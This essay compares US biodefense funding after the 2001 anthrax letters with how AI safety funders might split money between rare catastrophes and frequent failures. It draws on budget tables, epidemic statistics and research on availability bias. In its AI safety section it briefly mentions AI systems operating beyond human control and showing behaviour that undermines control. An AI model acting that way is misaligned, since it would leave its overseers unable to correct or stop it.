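# What US Biodefense Spending Teaches About Dividing AI Safety Funding Between Threat Types

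## Biodefense, AI safety funding and the comparison between them

Biodefense is government work to prevent, detect and respond to biological attacks, such as a release of anthrax spores or smallpox virus. In the United States it was a small specialist field until the anthrax letters of 2001. Congress then put tens of billions of dollars into it, while almost all deaths from infectious disease still had natural causes.

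Funders of artificial intelligence (AI) safety work now face a similar choice. Some of the harms they hope to prevent would be enormous but have never happened, while others happen every day and do a little damage each time. A dollar can often go toward preventing only one kind of harm, and there is no agreed method for dividing the total. The US government faced a choice of this kind in biodefense, spent heavily, and then saw what it had bought tested in practice.

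### What biodefense covers

The US government's definition of biodefense is wider than the one above. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the National Biodefense Strategy, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the emergency arm of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), includes natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks of human, animal and plant disease. The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) covers biological threats, pandemic preparedness and global health security together. The wider definition suits a government that may have to respond to an outbreak before it knows the cause. But it doesn't help determine whether defence against attack took money from defence against disease, because it counts both as biodefense. Answering that question requires the narrower definition and separate names for the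 two neighbouring fields.

Pandemic preparedness is work done in advance to limit the harm of a large outbreak, whatever its origin. Routine public health is ongoing work, such as vaccinating children, treating tuberculosis and tracing food poisoning, that continues whether or not an emergency is expected. BioWatch, a Homeland Security programme for detecting biological agents early, is part of biodefense, while a reserve of hens' eggs for making influenza vaccine is part of pandemic preparedness.

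*Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* describes how these fields separated and later partly merged. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had already shown that a natural disease could be as serious a threat as a terrorist attack, yet the BioShield Act of 2004 still directed billions of dollars to agents that Homeland Security had named as terrorist threats, including smallpox, anthrax and botulinum toxin. Natural pandemics got serious attention only in 2005, when avian influenza made headlines. A 2006 law then created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to develop countermeasures against both man-made and natural threats. This wider mission did not give routine public health a stable source of funding.

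Most of the spending does not fit a single category. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) reports a total of $78.8 billion in civilian biodefense budgets from fiscal year 2001 through the 2014 request. Only $13.9 billion of this was for dedicated programmes, which are useful only against deliberate attack, such as BioWatch or research on anthrax vaccine. The other $64.9 billion, about 82%, was for dual-purpose programmes that also had goals outside biodefense, such as grants that help hospitals cope with a sudden rush of patients and basic research on how infections cause disease.

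The common picture of the United States spending $80 billion on bioterrorism is therefore wrong, or at least badly incomplete. But the split is based on each programme's stated goals, and a programme with two stated goals may serve one of them poorly. Sell and Watson also excluded funding solely for pandemic influenza and funding for all-hazards programmes with no stated biodefense mission, so their total does not measure preparedness as a whole.

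### Who pays for it in the United States

Congress approves the funding, and several departments spend it. HHS accounted for $51.7 billion of Sell and Watson's total, the Department of Homeland Security for $11.6 billion and the Department of Defense for $9.5 billion. Nearly half of Homeland Security's share was for Project BioShield, a fund for medical countermeasures. HHS later took control of the fund. Medical countermeasures are the drugs, vaccines, tests and protective items that a government develops or holds for a health emergency.

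ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) sets out the stages of the work. PHEMCE is the body that coordinates the agencies. Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies judge which deliberate threats are serious. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for basic research. BARDA works with private companies to take promising products through late development and sometimes buys the products, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) plans how to distribute and use them, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores the supplies. The Defense Department does its own research and has paid to move former weapons scientists in foreign countries into other biological work.

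CDC also supports state and local health departments. After the attacks of 2001, Congress began to fund preparedness in these departments, and one result was CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme (Watson, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017, *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations*).

ASPR's fiscal 2026 budget is $3.69 billion (ASPR, 2026). Of that, BARDA gets $1.05 billion, the stockpile $1 billion, BioShield $850 million and pandemic influenza $308 million. CDC's core public health budget for the same year, which covers far more than emergencies, is $9.2 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the administration has proposed $5.5 billion for 2027.

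Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, found that neither Congress nor the White House budget office tracked biodefense spending as a whole, so the totals come from outside analysts. They estimated that fiscal 2017 funding for "health security", a wider category that includes nuclear and chemical threats, was $12.9 billion. About 13% of it went to bioterrorism and 10% to pandemic influenza and emerging infections, while more than half went to general preparedness. Watson and Watson asked for a dedicated White House leader to coordinate the programmes. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) was still asking for White House capacity to be restored.

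ASPR estimates that a well-developed set of countermeasures against every priority threat would cost $66.9 billion over five years, and expects to fall $33.5 billion short if funding stays flat. An agency's estimate of its own needs deserves some suspicion, but a shortfall of half means officials have to choose what to fund. ASPR says it balances products that work against several threats with products aimed at one.

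The division of labour is also shifting. According to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*, staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute had to remove the terms "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its web pages. An *Interagency Agreement* with the same institute sends NIH money to the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, for work on countermeasures.

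### AI safety funding and the AI threat types

AI safety funding is money for research, testing and policy work meant to keep AI systems from doing harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems already in use, and strengthening societal resilience. Bengio and colleagues made resilience a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough.

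AI safety funding has four main sources. Foundations such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and individual donors such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn make grants to researchers and non-profits. Governments fund public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and AI companies employ their own safety teams. No legislature votes on the total, and each funder can make decisions independently. The funders also have different incentives. Unreliable products put customers off, so a company has a commercial reason to fix everyday errors, but it may not have one to address a danger that falls mostly on outsiders.

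The most widely shared classification of the harms themselves has three categories. It comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

- Malicious use is deliberate harm by people with the help of AI: fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and the development of biological or chemical weapons.
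- Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code. They also include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".
- Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of very capable AI across society and the economy. Lost jobs and weakened human judgement are the examples treated at length. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same term differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

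These categories sort harms by cause, so they mix rare catastrophes with frequent failures. Malicious use includes both scam emails and engineered pandemics, and malfunctions include both a chatbot inventing a legal citation and an AI system escaping human control. A funder who gives a third of the budget to each category has therefore not decided how to divide money between rare catastrophes and frequent failures.

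The evidence is uneven in the same way. Harms from AI-generated media are well documented, while the case for future dangers rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. By July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues described behaviour that undermines human control as both an early warning and a major practical obstacle to safety testing.

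Biodefense and AI safety overlap on the threat of an AI-enabled biological attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes a revival of federal biosecurity work amid fears of such an attack.

### Expected loss and marginal return

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Marginal return is the harm averted by the next dollar spent on a programme, as distinct from the average dollar. The two can point in opposite directions, as they do for this pair of invented threats:

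| | Rare catastrophe | Frequent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any year | 1 in 250 | certain |
| Deaths when it happens | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |
| Expected loss per year | 4,000 deaths | 6,000 deaths |
| Deaths averted by the next $10 million | 80 | 40 |

The frequent failure has the larger expected loss. Suppose, though, that a programme against it already spends $100 million a year and averts 2,000 deaths. That averages 200 deaths averted per $10 million, but the cheap measures came first, so the next $10 million would avert only 40. Little has been tried against the catastrophe, and the same sum would cut its probability by a fiftieth, averting 80 expected deaths a year. The next $10 million should therefore go to preventing the catastrophe.

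Bengio, Clare and colleagues hope that a clear understanding of AI risks will let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". Read literally, this means dividing funding in proportion to expected loss, which in this example would give the larger share to the programme where an extra dollar achieves less.

The weak point of the calculation is the figure of 1 in 250. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, spending the same money on the catastrophe averts 20 expected deaths, fewer than spending it on the frequent failure. The two options avert equal numbers of expected deaths at 1 in 500. It would take many centuries of observation to tell a chance of 1 in 250 from one of 1 in 1,000.

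### Heavy tails in the epidemic record

Epidemic records cover some of those centuries. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) lists 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, stopping there because vaccines and effective treatments later changed how epidemics end. For the 182 with usable death counts, it gives an intensity, measured as deaths per year per thousand people in the world. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 had an intensity of 5.7, while COVID-19 had an intensity of 0.33, based on deaths reported up to mid-2021.

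Most of the 395 epidemics were small, and 244 of them had an intensity that was, or probably was, below 0.001. The large ones follow a power law, in which the chance that an epidemic exceeds intensity *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −0.71. When *x* is ten times larger, the chance falls to about a fifth, so a class of epidemics ten times as intense as another adds roughly twice as much to the expected loss.

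Harms that behave like this are heavy-tailed, meaning that the few largest events account for most of the total and past averages are misleading. Road deaths, by contrast, are predictable from one year to the next. For epidemics, an average over a quiet half-century omits the rare, large events that cause most of the harm, and a single such event can change the average greatly. If the curve continued forever, an exponent between 0 and −1 would make the average infinite. The size of the human population keeps it finite, but that limit is too high to help planners much.

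Marani and colleagues estimate that, at the rate of new outbreaks seen between 2000 and 2019, an epidemic at least as intense as that of 1918 occurs once in 880 years, and one at least as intense as COVID-19 once in 129. These estimates are uncertain. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) more than doubled the intervals first published. A standard model, which assumes that outbreaks arise at a constant rate, gives 235 years for an epidemic like that of 1918. Marani and colleagues reasonably reject that model, since the yearly number of epidemics in their record varies ninefold. But if environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, their own model would give 292 years.

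With those intervals in the invented example, spending the next $10 million on the catastrophe averts 85 expected deaths at one in 235 and 23 at one in 880. Spending it on the frequent failure averts 40. Three and a half centuries of data on a well-studied kind of disaster are therefore not enough to decide which programme should get the money, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

### Two questions, and why biodefense bears on them

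The first question is how to weigh rare catastrophes against frequent failures when the estimates for catastrophes are this uncertain. The second is how funding is affected by salience, meaning how readily a threat comes to mind because it is vivid, recent or much reported. When the evidence supports a wide range of answers, salience can influence which one people choose without anybody noticing. A frightening scenario may shift money towards preventing catastrophes, or a run of daily news stories may shift it towards preventing frequent failures.

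Biodefense is a useful comparison because the US government had to face both questions with real money at stake, and its budgets, purchases and performance in a pandemic are all on record. Later sections examine how far the differences between AI systems and pathogens, and between foundations and Congress, limit the comparison.

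## How the 2001 anthrax letters changed the federal budget

A week after the hijackings of September 11, 2001, someone began mailing envelopes of anthrax spores from New Jersey. Two, postmarked September 18, went to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw and the editor of the *New York Post*. Two more, postmarked October 9, went to Senators Thomas Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Leonard Cole, in a review for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, puts the total at about half a dozen. Doctors confirmed the first case on October 4. By then nine people already had the disease, which faulty diagnoses or laboratory tests had missed. Hughes and Gerberding (2002), in *Anthrax Bioterrorism*, counted 22 cases and five deaths. At least 30,000 more people needed antibiotics as a precaution.

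In August 2008 the FBI identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax for decades at the Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court heard the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. If that is right, the attack came from inside the biodefense programme, but Congress had set the programme's budgets years before the FBI named him.

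Specialists had asked for the money before the letters arrived. Henderson (1998), in *Bioterrorism as a public health threat*, argued that the country could mount a credible response only with "substantial additional resources". Some of the letters contaminated congressional office buildings. *Responding to Bioterrorism*, a legal analysis of the law that followed, treats this as one reason lawmakers grasped how unprepared the government was. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 passed almost unanimously and created a new assistant secretary at HHS to run preparedness.

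### The budget year by year

Fiscal 2001 ended on September 30, 2001, so it serves as the baseline. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) follows the money from there, in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Total | Without Project BioShield |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2002 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2003 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
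| 2004 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| 2005 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| 2006 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 2007 (estimate) | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2008 (request) | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Most of the early growth was in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A White House chart, *HHS Biodefense Funding*, shows the department's biodefense funding rising from $294 million in 2001 to $2.9 billion in 2002.

The best-known figures for the surge show a steeper rise, from $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005, an eighteenfold increase. They come from the same annual series of budget analyses as Sell and Watson's article and cover only civilian programmes. The Center's table also includes protective equipment for troops and emergency money for the Postal Service, so its starting figure is three times as large and its growth looks much slower. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank, made a third count.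 Its *Avoiding the Plague* puts spending at about $8 billion in 2007, some 330% above the level before September 11 after inflation, or a little over four times as much.

So biodefense spending grew fourfold or eighteenfold, depending on what one counts as biodefense in 2001. The increase in dollars is a better guide because it hardly depends on the baseline. Excluding BioShield, all three counts imply that annual biodefense spending rose by roughly $5 billion to $6 billion.

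BioShield has to be excluded because of how Congress funded it. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2007) explains the arrangement. Drug companies had little reason to develop an anthrax treatment they might never sell. BioShield let the government promise, up to eight years before delivery, to buy a fixed quantity at a fixed price, and it paid the company only if it delivered a product that met the specification. The promise was believable only if the money was already set aside, so in October 2003 Congress voted $5.6 billion to cover ten years, which is known as an advance appropriation. It released $890 million for 2004, $2.5 billion in 2005 and $2.2 billion in 2009, less small across-the-board cuts.

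Budget analysts count each instalment in the year it became available, regardless of what happened to it later. In 2005, $2.5 billion became available, but the government committed only $189 million of it that year. Without that instalment, civilian biodefense funding in 2005 was about $5.1 billion, which is twelve times the 2001 figure instead of eighteen. Another instalment had the same effect in 2009, when Sell and Watson's total rose from $5.5 billion to $8.2 billion, then fell to $5.7 billion the next year. Biodefense activity did not increase comparably in either year.

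A purchase guarantee is supposed to go unspent until a company delivers, so slow spending isn't in itself a failing of BioShield. But the program had other problems. Its first and largest contract, $878 million for a new anthrax vaccine, went to VaxGen, a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market, and HHS cancelled the contract in December 2006. The guarantee removed the risk that nobody would buy a finished product, but VaxGen still bore the whole risk that development would fail.

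Perhaps most surprisingly, funding fell little afterwards, even though no second attack came. Sell and Watson's total, excluding BioShield, stayed between $5.4 billion and $6.0 billion in every year from 2006 to 2013. A budget that began as a reaction to one event had become permanent, although inflation reduced its real value somewhat.

### How much was for attack alone

Many accounts treat all this money as spending on a handful of exotic agents. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, for instance, describes a US investment of around $79 billion in "civilian biodefense research". Sell and Watson's $78.8 billion is plainly the same sum, and much of it was never research. These are some of the largest items in their total:

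| Programme, fiscal 2001 to 2014 request | $ billions | Sell and Watson's class |
|---|---|---|
| NIH research on biodefense and emerging infections | 17.2 | dual-purpose |
| CDC grants for state and local preparedness | 10.3 | dual-purpose |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 7.0 | dual-purpose |
| Project BioShield | 5.8 | dedicated |
| Hospital preparedness grants | 5.2 | dual-purpose |
| Pentagon chemical and biological defence programme (biological part) | 4.9 | dual-purpose |
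| Homeland Security research on biological countermeasures | 2.0 | dedicated |
| BioWatch | 0.7 | dedicated |

In the last column, Sell and Watson classify whole budgets. They count all of a programme's money as dual-purpose if at least one major element concerns biodefense and the programme has any purpose beyond defence against deliberate attack. BioShield alone makes up about 42% of the $13.9 billion they class as dedicated.

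BioWatch is an example of a dedicated programme. It collects air samples in more than 30 cities, and laboratories test them for anthrax and other agents. Because it was built to detect aerosol releases, it is of little use against a disease that spreads from person to person. It also had problems with its intended task, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2010 that it faced "serious technical and operational challenges". The 2014 budget request included no money for its planned third generation.

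The rule favours the government, though, because it counts a programme as entirely dual-purpose even if 90% of its money goes to anthrax and only 10% to general immunology. Agencies also write their own statements of purpose, and a broad purpose is easier to defend in a budget hearing than a narrow one. Three of the dual-purpose classifications in the table are doubtful: the NIH research, the stockpile, and the Pentagon programme, which develops medical defences against biological weapons. Moving all three into the dedicated column would raise its share of the total from 18% to 55%, while moving half of each would raise it to 36%.

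Two other errors make the dedicated share too high. Sell and Watson count a $1.2 billion Pentagon programme as dedicated, although it helps build public health laboratories abroad. They also count all of BioShield, although their own chart shows about $2 billion leaving the fund for other uses, mostly BARDA's development work but also $137 million for pandemic influenza. BARDA's budget appears separately in the table, so they seem to have counted some of this money twice. Correcting both errors would lower the dedicated share to about 14%.

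A range of 14% to 55% is wide, but it is enough to reject the claim that nearly all the money went on exotic agents. The claim does hold for BioShield, where anthrax, smallpox and botulinum toxin accounted for 98% of the value of contracts awarded by mid-2007. It is weakest for the grants to health departments and hospitals, but even there the early training exercises centred on a smallpox release or a large cloud of anthrax, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*. The incident management skills that staff gained would carry over to an influenza outbreak better than the smallpox plans would.

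### The critics and the defenders

Bill Frist, then the Senate majority leader, called bioterrorism "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons*, and wanted a research effort that would dwarf the Manhattan Project. Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, strongly disagreed. His *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) observed that Congress had appropriated almost $30 billion in four years with virtually no threat analysis. He also criticized the exercises that had frightened officials. In one of them, Atlantic Storm, terrorists made and spread a dry smallpox powder, something neither the American nor the Soviet weapons programme ever achieved, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006). Mark Wheelis, an expert on biological weapons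 at the University of California, Davis, took a milder view. He accepted that a mass-casualty attack was possible but believed officials had greatly overestimated its likelihood.

Leitenberg's complaint about the missing analysis is easier to verify than his view of the threat. Homeland Security had to declare an agent a "material threat" before anyone could spend BioShield money on it, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the declaration did not indicate how large the threat was compared with others. Homeland Security delivered its first ranking of biological agents in 2006, when most of the surge was over. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that even this assessment did not show how much to worry about bioterrorism relative to other dangers, such as natural disease. Officials therefore had no basis for comparing the value of an extra dollar for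 anthrax with that of an extra dollar for influenza.

The defenders could cite their own expert panel, a commission set up by Congress. In December 2008, after interviewing more than 250 officials and outside experts, it concluded that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction within five years, and that the weapon would most likely be biological. No mass-casualty biological attack had occurred by the end of 2013, which is modest evidence against the commission. If it meant a 60% chance of a biological attack and a sceptic would have said 2%, five years without one were about two and a half times as likely on the sceptic's estimate as on the commission's. A reader who began undecided should lean towards the sceptic, but could still reasonably want some defence. Cole makes the related point that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, yet few people conclude that nuclear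 attack is a negligible threat.

Other critics argued that the programmes did harm. Within months of the letters, Sidel, Gould and Cohen (2002) warned in *Bioterrorism Preparedness* that the new strategies could undermine primary prevention of other health threats, such as emerging infections and pollution. Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004) later argued in *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness* that the programmes had contributed to "death, illness, and waste of public health resources without evidence of benefit". They cited deaths from the smallpox vaccination campaign and the evidence linking the anthrax spores to American military laboratories.

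The FBI's conclusion about Ivins made the point about laboratories hard to dismiss, because the government had by then greatly increased the number of people in his position. In Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*, the Rutgers microbiologist Richard Ebright put the number of people with access to live bioweapons agents at about 15,000, in some 400 institutions, a twenty- to thirtyfold increase. Cole similarly reports that about 700 people worked on dangerous agents before the letters and more than 14,000 did by 2008.

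Michael Kurilla, a research director at NIH's infectious-disease institute, told Scientific American that the country was "much better off" for the spending, with a new anthrax vaccine and a safer smallpox vaccine nearly complete. Cole agrees that more laboratories mean more chances of an accident, but calls the claim that the country became less safe overall "overwrought". He also admits that duplicated or ill-chosen projects wasted millions of dollars.

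Neither side measured whether the spending prevented more risk than it created. Twenty times as many people with access need not mean twenty times the risk, and one suspected attacker is too little data to estimate a rate. The objection is still serious for any funder whose defensive research produces dangerous knowledge or materials, because that research can make the harm it is meant to prevent more likely.

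Very little of the money went to prevention, meaning work to stop anyone from acquiring or using a biological weapon. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted $874 million for prevention from 2001 through the 2008 budget request, just under 2% of the total. About nine-tenths of this paid for cooperative work, mostly in former Soviet states, such as securing pathogens and finding civilian projects for weapons scientists. The rest covered export controls and laboratory regulation. Annual spending on prevention tripled from $40 million in 2001 to $122 million in 2007, but everything else grew faster.

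The 2% share alone does not show that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was right to want much more, because that depends on what further money could have achieved. Cooperative programmes need a willing partner, and by 2007 the Pentagon was scaling back its work with Russia because Russia would not cooperate. But the money was later put to use elsewhere. The Center's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008) reported that prevention funding had more than doubled since 2007, and by the 2014 request the Pentagon's cooperative programme alone was $306 million. This suggests that prevention programmes could have used more money in the early years, when Congress was adding billions to other programmes.

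### The grants that shrank

CDC grants to build up the capacity of state and local health departments rose from $67 million in 2001 to $940 million in 2002. They then fell in most years, and the 2014 request of $658 million was 30% below the 2002 level. The 2014 request for the hospital preparedness programme was $255 million, 46% below its 2006 funding of $474 million. Neither percentage accounts for inflation, so the real declines were larger.

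Despite these cuts, Sell and Watson's total without BioShield barely changed, from $5.8 billion in 2006 to $5.9 billion in 2013. Over the same period BARDA, which did not exist in early 2006, grew to $415 million a year. The Pentagon's civilian biodefense programmes nearly doubled, though part of that increase came from adding existing National Guard units to the count. Money shifted from the people who would run a response towards products and research, but nothing in the budget documents shows that the cuts funded the increases.

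*Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* concludes that preparedness money did not directly harm public health, although biodefense appeared to crowd out ordinary public health work in some health departments. Their preparedness offices had closets full of expensive new computers and communications equipment, while other divisions lost funding year after year. According to the paper, the damage came from assuming that health departments had a basic capacity that many of them lacked, and from basing emergency plans on that capacity. When the financial crisis of 2008 hit, states and localities made deep cuts, and tens of thousands of public health workers lost their jobs.

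Cole doubts that smaller biodefense budgets would have meant larger ones for health departments. This seems right for Congress, which had no fixed pot for infectious disease and voted the biodefense money because of the attacks. The argument is weaker for staff and attention. A department with a federal grant for smallpox drills has to assign someone to run them, and that person is then not tracing tuberculosis. (The dispute over NIH research grants, where the total was closer to fixed, is a separate case.)

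### The turn to all hazards

Congress changed the law after SARS and avian influenza showed that natural outbreaks could pose a comparable threat. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of December 2006 replaced a law about bioterrorism with one about emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural", a phrase that *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* quotes from the act's statement of purpose. The act also fixed part of BioShield's design by letting companies receive up to half of a contract's value at agreed milestones before delivery.

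HHS's plans were slow to reflect the act's wider purpose. The act required a strategy covering both biodefense and emerging infectious disease, but the Congressional Research Service noted in June 2007 that the strategy HHS had produced covered only biodefense, with a separate document still to come. Spending did broaden later, and from 2010 to 2019 BARDA awarded $959 million to develop antibiotics, which treat infections that kill people every year.

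Money for natural threats mostly came on top of the biodefense budget. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation listed nearly $8 billion for pandemic and avian influenza in a separate table, and its main series for biological weapons hardly changed in the same years. Congress could fund influenza work without deciding that anthrax mattered less, so the change was politically easy and nobody had to re-examine the original spending.

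Watson and Watson estimated health security funding at $12.9 billion in fiscal 2017. Bioterrorism accounted for 13%, or about $1.7 billion, and pandemic influenza and emerging infections for 10%, or $1.3 billion. Radiological and nuclear threats accounted for about 20% and chemical threats for 3%. The bioterrorism figure is twice what Sell and Watson counted for dedicated programmes in the 2014 request under a stricter rule, so some of the gap between $1.7 billion and $1.3 billion may reflect classification. Even so, sixteen years after the letters and three years before COVID-19, funding labelled for deliberate attack was still at least comparable to funding labelled for natural epidemics.

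## What research shows about attention and spending on risks

Critics argued that fear drove the post-2001 surge in biodefense spending. Budget tables can't confirm this, because they show what Congress spent and not why. But psychologists, economists and political scientists have tested parts of the idea on other dangers, mainly accidents and natural disasters. Their work suggests how a vivid event leads to public spending. People overestimate how common such events are, and when they are afraid, they don't consider the odds. News coverage spreads the alarm, and politicians respond to what voters notice. Nobody has traced a single event through all of these steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

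### Judging what kills people

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This usually works because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it fails when an event is memorable for some other reason.

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) measured how far people can misjudge the frequency of different causes of death. The researchers asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more Americans, and by how many times. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose stroke. On average, the students answered that accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke.

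In another experiment, 74 students estimated yearly deaths directly, after learning the approximate figure for either car accidents or electrocutions. Both groups overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. The overestimated causes included botulism and smallpox, on which Project BioShield later spent heavily. Botulism killed about two Americans a year, but the groups' average estimates were 379 and 88. Smallpox had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, but the average estimates were 88 and 37.

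Newspapers were one suspected cause of the errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths reported in the local paper on 184 days in 1975. It reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death, and no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. The number of deaths reported from each cause correlated only 0.33 with the true frequency. It correlated between 0.56 and 0.59 with the students' errors, after allowing for their general tendency to overestimate rare causes. This doesn't prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may print what readers already find gripping. In a final experiment, explaining the bias to people did not enable them to correct it.

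The students still had a rough sense of which causes were deadlier. Their estimates rose with the true numbers, and they could generally pick the deadlier of two causes when it killed at least twice as many people as the other. But salience distorted their estimates, often by more than a factor of ten.

### Fear and small probabilities

People can also know the odds and disregard them. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid some chance of a bad outcome. For a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10.

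Sunstein then ran his own experiment with 83 law students, who named the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and half the students read a gruesome description of the cancer. With the plain description, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average offer from $71 to $194, or 173%. With the gruesome one, it raised the average from $133 to $241, or 81%. Sunstein had predicted a smaller increase with the gruesome description, but the difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about 20 students per group. Later experiments gave stronger results. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report that offers to remove a vividly described arsenic risk did not vary when the risk changed tenfold.

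These answers are mostly about hypothetical payments, and people may be more careful with real money. Besides emotion, another explanation is that a small probability means little to people without another to compare it with. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, whose work Sunstein cites, found that people shown only one risk each would pay the same average insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million.

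That is a serious problem for anyone dividing a budget between rare catastrophes and frequent failures, because the right choice can depend on differences between small probabilities.

### How alarm spreads

It takes more than one person's fear to make a legislature act. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a fear can spread to many people. In an availability cascade, a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more of them repeat it. Some adopt the belief because they assume others know more than they do. Others hide their doubts because they don't want to look callous or foolish. Campaigners can start a cascade on purpose by keeping a frightening case in the news.

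Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a canal that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 local newspaper stories alarmed a resident, Lois Gibbs, who organized her neighbours and eventually reached national television. The state's health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril", and the governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In May 1980 a government-commissioned study of chromosome damage, which reviewers later discredited, reached the front page of the *New York Times*. An expert panel that year endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its findings had little influence. Congress passed the Superfund law the same year, with $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion.

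Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody had shown that the contamination posed a significant risk to anyone. Their case against Superfund itself is weaker, because the fund paid to clean up sites across the country and a false alarm at one is little evidence about the others. The Environmental Protection Agency had also been drafting a clean-up law before the 1978 publicity, much as Henderson and others had asked for biodefense money before the anthrax letters. In both cases, the event seems to have given an existing proposal the votes it needed.

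One case also can't show that publicity changed the decision, especially a case that Kuran and Sunstein chose to illustrate their theory. They admit in a footnote that they use the story to exploit their readers' own reliance on availability. Testing whether publicity changes decisions requires cases in which coverage varied for reasons unrelated to the danger.

### News coverage and disaster relief

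*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) describes two storms of similar size in India. One killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day a student shot six classmates near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no US government relief. The other storm struck a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief money.

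To see whether this was a general pattern, Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. About 10% appeared on the network evening news, and about 19% received relief from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. Severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, so a correlation between the two would not show that coverage leads to aid. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore measured competing news, using whether the Olympic Games were on and how many minutes the networks gave to their top three stories in the weeks after the disaster. The Olympics don't affect how much help disaster victims need, so if relief falls during the Games, the most likely reason is that Olympic coverage has displaced disasters from the news.

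Relief fell during the Olympics and whenever other big stories were plentiful, even after adjusting for the numbers killed and affected. The estimated effect of coverage on relief was large. Coverage also depended heavily on the type of disaster and where it happened. To have the same chance of coverage, a drought had to kill 40,000 people for every one killed by a volcano, and a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe.

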